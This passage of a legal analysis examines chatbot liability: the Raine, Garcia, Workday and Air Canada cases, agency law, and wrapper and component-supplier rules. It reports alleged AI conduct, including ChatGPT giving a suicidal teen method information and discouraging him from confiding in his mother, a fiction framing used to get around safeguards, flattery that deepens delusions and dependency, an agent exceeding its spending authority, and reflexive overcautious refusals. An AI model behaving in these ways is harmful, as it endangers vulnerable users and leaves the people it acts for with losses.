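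Judge Conway left open whether a chatbot's output can be speech. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, criticises her constitutional analysis as cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. It asked her to let an appeal court decide the question immediately, arguing in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that early rulings on new technologies can influence later courts for years. No appeal court ruled on it because Character.AI settled, as Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. No jury decided whether the design was defective, and other courts are free to rule differently.

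### *Raine* and the misuse defence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and then confided in it about suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT repeatedly suggested that he seek help, but it also gave him information about methods, helped with a suicide note and discouraged him from talking to his mother.

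Two of their allegations are especially relevant to a design defect claim. They say that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages but the company did nothing. They also say that before OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model Adam used, it removed a safeguard that automatically ended conversations about suicide. If they can prove that OpenAI removed this safeguard, they won't need to propose a hypothetical safer design, because OpenAI had already built one.

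OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and had got around its warnings by pretending his questions were about a fictional character. It said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT and had found information on suicide elsewhere.

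The argument from the terms of use seems the weakest. A maker can sometimes avoid liability when a customer uses its product in a way nobody could have expected. But OpenAI's ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm suggests that it expected some people to try. A suicidal teenager is also unlikely to read the terms before using ChatGPT.

OpenAI's claim about the 100 referrals is stronger, since it suggests that ChatGPT did much of what a safe design should do. But it could also hurt the company, because a jury may ask why a system that detected the danger 100 times continued the conversation. Whether Adam tricked the system also matters, though pretending to talk about a fictional character is one of the easiest tricks to foresee.

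The evidence about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts is probably OpenAI's best argument, because it concerns causation and would matter even if the design was bad. It does not settle the case, since a product can contribute to the death of someone who was already vulnerable, and that vulnerability may be a reason to design the product more carefully. But the family will have to show that ChatGPT made a real difference.

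### Has a court decided whether ChatGPT is a product?

No court appears to have ruled on this. On 3 February 2026 a San Francisco judge put *Raine* and 11 other cases against OpenAI into a joint proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all the cases until a new judge took over and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. Those challenges are the usual way to get an early ruling on whether something is a product.

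The proceeding has grown quickly. Lawyers told the court in July that about two dozen lawsuits could soon become 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). On 1 December, Focal News counted 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, mostly alleging strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. A central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

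Judge Schulman will not find a clear answer in earlier Californian cases about apps. In a lawsuit against Snapchat, a judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and refused to dismiss the product claims. In Rulings.law's *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a San Diego judge let a product claim over the Uber app continue, but only because a court must accept the facts alleged in a complaint at that stage. In the federal litigation over social media, a judge examined individual functions rather than classify whole platforms. SCOCAblog favours treating such features as products, but reports that another Californian court classified social media as a service, partly because it is intangible.

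That last ruling came in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, in which a young woman blamed social media companies for her addiction and depression. The judge thought that neither test for a design defect suited platforms that everyone uses differently. She considered negligence more flexible than product liability law, which she said was made for other problems.

SCOCAblog replies that this confuses the product with its output. A hammer is a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture, and a social media company gives everyone the same underlying software. The reply is fairly convincing for infinite scrolling, which does much the same thing for each user. It is less convincing for a chatbot, because users mainly want the individual answer. On the other hand, a chatbot's maker cannot say that another user wrote the harmful words.

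The *K.G.M.* case also shows that a plaintiff can win even after losing the argument about products. On 25 March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, even though the product claims never reached it. The jurors examined features such as autoplay, but they did so to decide whether the companies had taken reasonable care, so Epstein Becker Green's description of the jury as applying "product liability logic" is true only in a loose sense.

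National Law Review therefore seems to go too far in calling OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a service potentially "dispositive". If a court accepts that description, the families can't rely on strict liability and must prove that OpenAI was careless, but they could still use evidence of rushed safety tests or ignored alerts. The two routes may also differ less than they seem to, because the risk-benefit test and many warning claims already depend on what a sensible company would have done.

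Calling ChatGPT a service could create new duties. In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI over a person's use of ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer, alleging that ChatGPT practised law without a licence. That claim makes more sense if ChatGPT is treated as an adviser than if it is treated as a product.

### What if the user commits a crime?

Adam Raine's family is suing over harm to the user himself. The misuse defence looks stronger when the user deliberately kills someone else, since most people would blame the killer first. Vandana Joshi's lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting tests this, as she says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband.

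In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plan, and that the law did not oblige it to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi replied in October that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

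OpenAI's first argument is partly convincing. A question about how a gun works may come from a hunter or a crime writer, and a company that reported everyone who asked would report many innocent people to the police. But ChatGPT responds to a whole conversation, and a series of questions may reveal a plan that no single question does. Much will depend on what the gunman typed. If he never mentioned violence, it is hard to see what design would have stopped him without making ChatGPT useless to many others.

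The lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are harder for OpenAI to answer. The company had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" before the attack in February 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). New complaints filed by September allege that public relations officials overruled the safety team's recommendation to tell the authorities, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI disputes this account. If it is true, OpenAI cannot easily say it was unaware of the danger, and the families hardly need to argue that the model was a defective product, because they could argue that people at OpenAI made a careless decision.

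A developer can share the blame with a user who kills someone. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiment heavily blamed both the developer and a malicious user when the user exploited a danger the developer already knew about. The law can also hold a company responsible for failing to guard against another person's crime, at least where the crime was foreseeable and the company owed the victim a duty.

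The case of Stein-Erik Soelberg falls between *Raine* and the shootings. Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her, as Fortune (2025) reported. Adams was not the user, so OpenAI cannot accuse her of misusing ChatGPT. It can blame her son, but the estate says ChatGPT made his delusions worse.

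Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court. On 13 April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause that case in favour of the one brought for his mother. The order did not decide that ChatGPT was a product or that it had a defect, but it is useful for thinking about causation. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the judge's explanation that encouraging delusions and self-harm is not necessarily the same problem as encouraging harm to others. Daily Journal adds that a warning claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and OpenAI may have known more about one than the other.

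### The states sue over promises of safety

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Florida had already sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The harms alleged in the complaints include encouragement of violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice, and flattery that builds dependency. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa adds a count about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

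The states use much of the same evidence as the families, but their main theory, that OpenAI deceived consumers, avoids some of the families' problems. To prove deception, a state usually doesn't need to show that a particular answer caused a particular death. It also doesn't matter much whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, since a company can make false promises about either. OpenAI can defend itself by showing that its statements were accurate, or too vague for anyone to rely on.

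This approach may also suit cases of bad advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a lawsuit in which a pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. The alleged harm came from the content of the answers, so Judge Conway's distinction between design and ideas might defeat part of a product claim. A complaint that OpenAI had promised reliable answers would avoid this difficulty. If the travel firm had promised accuracy, its customer could make a similar complaint about her visa, and it would matter less that she lost only money.

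### The case against product liability

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act looks like a weak defence for chatbots. It generally prevents courts from treating an internet company as the publisher of what other people post, and it has protected social networks for decades, but a chatbot's replies come from the company's own system. Stan reports that courts have already rejected the defence for chatbots, and according to National Law Review, it is highly unlikely to succeed for AI companies.

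The free speech objection is much stronger. American courts have protected television programmes, rap music and the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, and FIRE points out that the First Amendment has barred similar lawsuits against other media for decades. If a reader kills himself after finishing a novel that romanticises suicide, his family cannot normally sue the publisher for a defective book. Readers have an interest in difficult ideas even if some readers react badly.

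A user can tell a chatbot that he is suicidal, and the chatbot, unlike a novel, can adapt its next reply to what he has said. This difference supports requiring chatbots to detect danger and respond to it. It provides much less support for making developers pay damages whenever a chatbot discusses death, though courts could easily adopt that broader rule if juries read only the most disturbing messages.

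Developers also warn that liability will hold back useful technology. Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* reports that lawyers in *Garcia* predicted a "chilling effect" on the AI industry. Eric Goldman's blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* raises the possibility that lawyers will "overrun and extinguish" the industry. So far that looks unlikely for the largest companies. OpenAI was releasing new agents in October 2026 while facing dozens of lawsuits. But a small developer might not survive a single such case, even one it would eventually win.

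A more likely harm is that chatbots become too cautious. A company that fears lawsuits could make its chatbot recite a helpline number and stop whenever someone mentions suicide. Some users would be safer, but others would lose a conversation that was helping them, and nobody would sue over that. A jury applying the risk-benefit test can weigh these losses if someone presents evidence of them.

Developers can also object that users make their own choices. American courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's suicide, because they saw it as the free act of the person who died. An adult who knows he is talking to a machine, asks it for dangerous information and ignores its advice has a weaker claim than a 14-year-old who believes a character loves him. Zane Shamblin, whose parents are among those suing OpenAI, was 23 when he died, according to McGuireWoods'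 *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

Besides age, the families allege that months of flattery and false intimacy damaged the judgment that a free choice depends on. If they can prove that, it makes little sense to treat the user's choice as entirely independent of the design. Otherwise, the user's decision remains a serious obstacle, even if they show that the chatbot behaved terribly.

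## What would follow if the law treated a model as an agent?

The families suing OpenAI have to show what was wrong with ChatGPT's design. If a model were an agent in the legal sense, a victim might be able to claim from whomever the model was acting for without showing a design fault. But people use the word "agent" in at least three ways, and only the legal sense has this effect.

### Software agents, legal agents and moral agents

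In computer science, an agent is software that takes in information, acts, checks the result and repeats. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) defines an AI agent as an artificial entity that pursues an objective by changing its environment. A chatbot that rebooks a whole trip qualifies as an agent, but one that only answers a visa question barely does.

In law, an agent is a representative. Riedl and Desai quote the definition in the Restatement, an influential summary of American case law. Under that definition, an agency relationship arises when one person, the principal, shows that she wants another to act on her behalf and under her control, and the other agrees. The agent then owes the principal loyalty.

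Philosophers use "moral agent" to mean someone who can deserve blame. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) say in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that Western law and philosophy require an agent to be a conscious self with subjective experience, intent and the capacity for rational judgment.

An estate agent who sells a house is both a legal agent and a moral agent. A burglar working alone is a moral agent but not a legal agent, because the burglar represents nobody. A company can be a legal agent although it has no consciousness. A shopping bot is a software agent, and people disagree about whether it is also a legal or moral agent.

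Arguments about AI often shift between different meanings of "agent". A company might say that its model acted autonomously, so the model is to blame and the company is not. Air Canada came close to this when it argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. This argument treats a software agent as a moral agent. Even if the model were a moral agent, it wouldn't follow that the company is blameless, since employees are moral agents and their employers are still liable for wrongs they commit at work.

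People also make the opposite mistake of concluding that a model cannot represent anyone because it has no mind. A better objection is that the Restatement's definition requires two persons and an agreement between them, and software does not agree to anything. Gabison and Xian (2025) make a smaller slip in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* when they write that the actions of AI agents become "more accountable" as the agents become more autonomous. Autonomy makes a system more of an agent in the software sense, but it doesn't give a victim anyone to sue. Elsewhere they are more careful and accept that current systems cannot form a genuine agency relationship.

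### What would vicarious liability require?

A court could still treat a model as if it were an employee. The court would then need to find that the principal had enough control over the model, that the model did something wrong, and that it did so in the course of its work.

An employer controls, or has the right to control, how an employee works. Someone who orders only a result, such as a new roof, has usually hired an independent contractor and is not liable for the contractor's carelessness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that a deployer probably has enough control if it can configure, constrain and terminate its AI agent. The travel firm can do all of this to its chatbot. It cannot observe how the model reaches an answer, but employers have the same limitation with human clerks.

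A chatbot cannot commit a legal wrong, but a court could avoid this problem by asking whether the same answer would have been negligent if a clerk had given it.

The last requirement excludes what lawyers call a frolic, such as a private trip in the company van. The employer is still liable for a smaller deviation, called a detour. Yao compares an employee on a frolic to an AI system that drifts away from anything its user wanted. The user would owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

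The comparison is awkward because a driver who takes the van to the beach is pursuing his own purposes, whereas a chatbot that invents a visa rule is doing its assigned job badly. If courts applied the frolic rule to deployers, the travel firm could escape liability when its chatbot behaved most strangely. Yao's proposal still protects victims, but only because it applies product liability where the employment analogy no longer fits.

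### Whose agent is it?

Even if a court accepted the analogy, it would have to decide who the principal was. Suppose the travel chatbot also ordered a $300 private car for the stopover at the customer's request. The driver waited at the airport for a passenger who never arrived, and now wants to be paid. Assume that the chatbot had authority to order the car, and that its visa answer would have been a legal wrong if a clerk had given it.

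| Loss | If the travel firm is the principal | If the customer is the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Fares and hotels lost through the visa answer ($2,400) | The firm pays | The customer bears the loss |
| The driver's bill ($300) | The firm pays | The customer pays |
| Total cost to the customer | $0 | $2,700 |

Who pays depends on whom the chatbot works for, because vicarious liability protects outsiders. The customer is an outsider if the firm's agent misled her, but not if the chatbot was working for her. A human agent would owe her damages for careless advice, but a chatbot has no money. She could still sue the firm for negligence or the AI company over a defective product, but calling the chatbot an agent would not have helped her.

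Yao recounts a similar real case, reported by the *New York Times*, in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

Agency law holds human agents responsible when they exceed their authority. In an example from Riedl and Desai, an agent authorised to spend $100 on a courier spends $150 and has to cover the extra $50 himself, but nobody can collect that money from software. Yao would treat Heyneman like someone who hires an independent contractor, since he set the goal and left the method to the software. The developer or deployer might then be liable for letting the software make large commitments without a spending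 limit or a request for confirmation. This seems fair, but the contractor analogy only explains why Heyneman should not pay. A human contractor would be liable himself, so Yao needs a separate argument about unsafe design to hold the developer liable.

Whether the agent has been disloyal also depends on who its principal is. Riedl and Desai imagine an AI agent that finds an item at $425 but buys it for $450, because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this to his principal would break his duty of loyalty. A shop assistant who steered a customer towards the more expensive item might not, because he works for the shop. A company that advertises a "personal assistant" suggests that the software works for the user, and the company should not be able to say otherwise after taking a commission.

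The Ninth Circuit avoided these questions in *Amazon v. Perplexity* by calling the Assistant a tool. The law could instead accept more than one principal. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the field, describes a proposal by the legal scholar Lior under which the developer and the deployer could both be principals, strictly and jointly liable for harm.

For an ordinary website chatbot, the travel firm seems by far the best candidate for the principal. It wrote the standing instructions, can switch the chatbot off, and uses it in place of a clerk, while the customer only typed one question. It is less clear who the principal is when the customer pays for the assistant herself and uses it to deal with many shops.

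### Agents that use other agents

The chain gets longer when one model delegates to others. Suppose the travel chatbot is an orchestrator, a model that divides a task among other models, called subagents. One subagent, from a different company, looks up visa rules, and another books flights. The visa subagent makes a mistake, and the booking subagent relies on it.

Gabison and Xian point out that the human principal may never see the messages between the models, and has less control over the subagents than over the orchestrator. One model's error can also lead to errors in others, as in the travel example. If only the orchestrator's provider had to pay, the companies that supply subagents would have little reason to improve them.

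Gabison and Xian also consider holding the principal responsible for its own carelessness, which avoids the problem that a model cannot commit a wrong. A principal can be liable for negligent selection if it picks an unsuitable agent for a task, and for negligent supervision if it fails to monitor the agent properly. They think a human's choice of the first AI agent falls under selection, while that agent's choice of subagents is more likely to fall under supervision. The care required depends on the risk, so an agent that designs a public library and orders the materials needs closer monitoring than one that books a holiday.

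If nobody can work out which model caused the harm, courts may turn to joint and several liability. The travel customer could then recover the whole $2,400 from any one of the companies involved, which would have to pursue the others for their shares. This is good for her, but it could be hard on a travel firm with twelve employees if she chose to sue it. Gabison and Xian therefore recommend that the companies agree on their shares by contract beforehand. Mukherjee and Chang would largely give up on tracing such harms. They favour strict liability for the enterprise, or sector-specific schemes that compensate victims without proof of fault.

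### The company as agent: *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known American case about AI and agency concerns a company, Workday, which sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and was rejected every time. Once, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and got a rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday but none of the employers.

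Federal discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* continue on this basis. She accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated to it the job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward.

Judge Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly designs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about this. So if the vendor could not be liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be.

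The agent in this theory is Workday, which has assets and can appear in court. Its software is only the means by which it does the work. Chang defends the ruling on these grounds in *Algorithm as Agent*, arguing that a vendor is an agent if it decides who advances, whether it uses an algorithm or human judgment. But the essay's last sentence begins "The algorithm was always the agent", which blurs the distinction between Workday and its software. If the algorithm were the agent instead of Workday, Mobley would have nobody to sue under this theory.

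*Mobley* also differs from a vicarious liability claim. Mobley is trying to hold an agent liable for its own conduct, whereas the travel customer would be trying to hold a principal liable for its agent's conduct.

Workday could object that employers don't control a system whose rules they cannot inspect. Chang replies that a principal can have control through a right it rarely uses. Employers can end the contract, turn off features, audit the results or overrule a decision. This reply is reasonable, although the right to overrule a rejection is of little use if nobody at the employer ever sees the application.

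Not every software vendor would be an agent. Judge Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program that an employer uses to sort workers by birth date and remove everyone over 40. Products that recommend candidates to a human recruiter fall between the two. Chang would treat the vendor of such a product as an agent if recruiters almost never reject its recommendations.

The theory may not apply much beyond employment, because it depends on statutes that mention agents. The travel customer has no such statute to use against the AI company. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. FMG Law reports that a ruling in June 2026 let some theories about disability proceed. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Workday asked the court in November to split a joint age-discrimination action by more than 15,000 applicants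 into individual suits, with a hearing set for March 2027.

### The chatbot that promised compensation

A Chinese court has considered whether a chatbot can make promises on its developer's behalf. A man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When he objected, it repeated that the campus existed, told him he would receive 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

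The court dismissed his claim in December 2025. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court held that the chatbot could not make a binding promise of its own because Chinese law does not recognise AI as a legal subject. The court also held that the chatbot was not the company's agent, representative or messenger, since nothing showed that the company had used it to convey such an offer. It added that Liang could not reasonably rely on the promise.

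Liang also lost his claim over the false information itself. The court treated the chatbot as a service, so he had to prove fault. It found that the company had given clear warnings and used standard methods to improve accuracy. Liang had not shown harm either, because the invented campus had not affected his later decisions, as Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports. Neither side appealed.

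This was an easy case for the company because few people would expect a general-purpose chatbot to have authority to give away 100,000 yuan. The court relied on the circumstances and on ordinary business practice, so under the same reasoning a court could reach a different result if a shop assigned a chatbot to handle refunds and the chatbot promised one.

### Agents without intentions

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would hold a company to a contract that an AI agent makes on its behalf, even if nobody at the company knew what the agent was doing. Their paper, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), is mainly about rules that depend on a state of mind. One is the American defamation rule that a public figure must prove more than carelessness, which Walters failed to do. Another lets a copyright owner receive up to $150,000 per work if the infringement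 was wilful. If a program has no intentions, a company might avoid such rules by letting the program do the work.

Ayres and Balkin propose two approaches. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it could ignore intention and apply an objective standard, asking whether the people who designed, trained and used the program took reasonable care. Neither approach requires the court to look for thoughts inside the model. Ayres and Balkin regard human beings as "always the real parties in interest".

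Each party's duties would depend on its role, since one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third offer it to the public. Designers should choose training material carefully, test for risks, filter harmful output and keep the system up to date. A warning would not excuse a careless design. Users who publish claims a model has generated about someone should check them first, at least while fabrications remain common enough to matter.

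In the travel case, this approach would lead to questions that a court could answer, such as whether the AI company tested its model for invented entry rules and whether the travel firm tried some visa questions before launch. Ayres and Balkin also say that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. The firm would therefore owe its customer the care she could expect from a competent clerk.

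Despite its title, the proposal relies rather little on agency. When Ayres and Balkin discuss false accusations like the one in *Walters v. OpenAI*, they prefer to compare the model to a defectively designed product and reject the comparison to a careless journalist. The developer then faces arguments about filters, tests and warnings, much like those in the lawsuits over suicides.

The strongest objection to the proposal concerns free speech. Courts ask what a human speaker actually knew partly because people who fear lawsuits may stop saying true and useful things. Ayres and Balkin answer that a program has no liberty to protect and does not fear lawsuits. But its developer does, and if a newspaper could escape liability for an honest but careless mistake about a senator and an AI company could not, the company might keep its chatbot from discussing senators' alleged misconduct at all.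 Ayres and Balkin reply that listeners' interests do not normally change the legal standard. They are right about the standard, but listeners would still lose something if chatbots avoided these subjects.

Some scholars also think AI systems might be able to act intentionally. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) cite experiments in which AI agents stuck to goals and developed strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. These factors could matter if a system pursued a harmful plan that nobody foresaw, because Ayres and Balkin's presumption covers only foreseeable consequences.

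### Could the system itself be a legal person?

A more radical solution is to make the system itself liable for the damage it causes. In 2016 a draft report for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. In a resolution of February 2017, the Parliament asked the European Commission to consider the idea, but it never became law.

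The attraction is that a victim could claim directly from the robot, provided it had money or insurance, without having to find out which engineer or company made the mistake.

The main objection is that companies could use electronic persons to limit their liability, as businesses have done with ordinary companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a New York case from 1966, a man hit by a taxi alleged that its owner had divided his business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that he had not alleged enough to make the owner pay personally. A travel firm could likewise set up its chatbot as a separate person with $500 in the bank, leaving a customer who was owed $2,400 short by $1,900.

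Lawmakers could require every electronic person to carry enough insurance, but they could just as easily require this of the travel firm or the AI company, and then the chatbot would not need to be a legal person.

Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a further objection from Shruti Rajagopalan. The law has long recognised non-human persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but they have always acted through human officeholders. A court can question, prosecute or replace a company's directors. An AI agent may act with no identifiable human in that position, and making it a legal person would not change that.

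Gervais and Nay think the law can get the practical benefits without granting AI systems personhood. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, they separate an entity's legal status from who is responsible for its conduct. Courts could attribute an AI system's actions to a developer, deployer or user while still treating the system as a thing in law.

Defenders of a special status have become more cautious since 2017. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, for example, accepts that treating current systems as objects is adequate, and leans towards personhood only for some more advanced ones. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* describes a more limited proposal, which would make AI agents "legal actors" that have duties without being legal persons. *Law-Following AI* (2025) gives a reason for a similar approach. AI agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts can also do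 things that would be crimes or torts if a human did them, so their designers should make them obey the law.

Giving a model duties but no rights would answer part of the shield objection, because the model could not own the assets or sign the contracts that a sham company needs. It could also help with vicarious liability. If a chatbot breached a duty of care, a court could identify that breach as the wrong its principal had to pay for. But a court can reach the same result by asking how a careful clerk would have behaved, without deciding whether the duty belonged to the model, to one copy of it, or to a version its developer had since withdrawn.

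## What does a company that wraps another firm's model answer for?

A court can ask how a careful clerk would have behaved to help it decide whether a chatbot's answer was careless. But it needs another test to decide which company should pay when one firm trained the model and another put its name on the chatbot.

### How a thin wrapper works

The travel firm's chatbot is a thin wrapper, a service that adds little to another company's model beyond instructions, an interface and a brand. When the customer types her question about the stopover, the firm's software assembles a longer text, called a prompt. The prompt begins with the firm's standing instructions, such as to be friendly and discuss only travel. Many wrappers then search a set of documents and add passages that look relevant, such as a page on visa rules. The customer's question goes at the end. The software sends the prompt to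 the AI company's servers through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, and displays the reply under the travel firm's logo.

The travel firm never holds a copy of the model, and it can change anything in the prompt but nothing in the training. The AI company controls the training but does not know whether the firm's page on visas is up to date.

Even a very thin wrapper can perform an important task. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a recruiting tool that puts a job description and a batch of CVs into a prepared template, sends them to a general-purpose system and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. A competent programmer could probably build this tool in a day.

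When a wrapper gives a bad answer, the fault may lie in the underlying model, in what the wrapper added, or in the decision to use that model for that job.

| Source of the failure | In the travel case | Who could most easily prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The base model | The prompt contains the correct visa rule, but the model misstates it | The AI company, through training and tests |
| The wrapper's instructions or data | The firm's visa page is two years old, and the model repeats it accurately | The travel firm, by updating the page |
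| The match between model and use | The firm lets the model answer visa questions from memory | The travel firm, by blocking them or adding an official source |

The firm can often tell these apart from its logs. If the right page was in the prompt, the model is the likely culprit.

Some failures have two causes, however. Schnurr considers a vendor that replaces the model underneath a recruiting system with a newer version, which changes how accurately the system ranks people. In another of his examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risks of surgery and a second to decide, from those estimates, when to alert ward staff. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but the second may get worse even though nobody has changed it. The same could happen to the travel firm if it wrote and tested its instructions for last year's model. The firm should probably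 repeat its tests after an update, but it can do so only if the AI company tells it about the update.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision about a company's chatbot concerns an Air Canada refund. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt used the airline's website to look for a flight there from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the chatbot also linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought full-fare flights in both directions and applied for a partial refund within a week of the first booking. An airline employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

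In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided mostly for Moffatt. The airline had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. That phrase is his, though people often attribute it to Air Canada. He called the argument "remarkable" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website.

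Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a false or misleading statement and reasonable reliance on it, in addition to the usual elements of negligence. Rivers found that the airline owed its customer a duty and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, so the airline was liable even though another page had the correct information.

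Rivers awarded Moffatt CA$650.88 in damages, or CA$812.02 with interest and fees. The award should probably have been ten dollars higher, because the two fares listed in the decision add up to CA$1,640.36, but the tribunal used a total of CA$1,630.36.

The decision makes it hard for a deployer to blame its own chatbot, or to expect customers to check one page of its website against another. But it is a weak precedent. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), discussing *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* on a mailing list, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as a small step beyond earlier law on tools a company had programmed in advance.

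The step may be even smaller than that. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and Moffatt used it a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The wrong advice may have come from a script that an employee wrote, in which case the carelessness is easy to identify. A firm that gave a language model the correct policy, tested it on hundreds of questions and still got one wrong answer would have a better defence. Rivers did not have to say how much testing is enough.

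Nobody in the case asked who had built the chatbot, so the decision doesn't settle what a supplier would have owed to Moffatt or the airline. It also doesn't rule out a defence based on contract terms. Air Canada tried one but never gave the tribunal the terms it was relying on.

The travel customer could use the same reasoning against the travel firm, but the firm could reply that entry rules come from a foreign government and that she should have asked the embassy. Air Canada had no such argument, because an airline is the best authority on its own refunds. A tribunal might still side with the customer, since people use travel firms partly to avoid checking such rules themselves.

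### Google and the rule on components

If the travel firm cannot pay, the customer will look to the AI company that supplied the model. American product law treats the supplier of a component differently from the maker of the finished product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied Florida's version of the rule. The supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the product's design and that integration made the product defective. Otherwise, the supplier is usually not liable for defects in the finished product.

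Megan Garcia, whose son died after using Character.AI, claimed that Google was liable as a component supplier. Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that she had not identified any proprietary Google part in it. Judge Anne Conway agreed with Google on one point, that it would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. She cited a case in which generic drug makers had copied a brand-name drug's label, which did not make the brand's makers component suppliers.

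But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that its cloud service had provided the specialised chips the product could not have existed without. Judge Conway held that these allegations, if true, were enough for the claim to continue. She distinguished a case about a company that had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, where the collaboration did not count as taking a substantial part in integrating the seats into the car.

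The judge also allowed a claim that Google aided and abetted wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it. To show knowledge, Garcia relied on internal Google research into the dangers of LaMDA, the model on which she says Character.AI was built. Routine services would not have counted as substantial help, but Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

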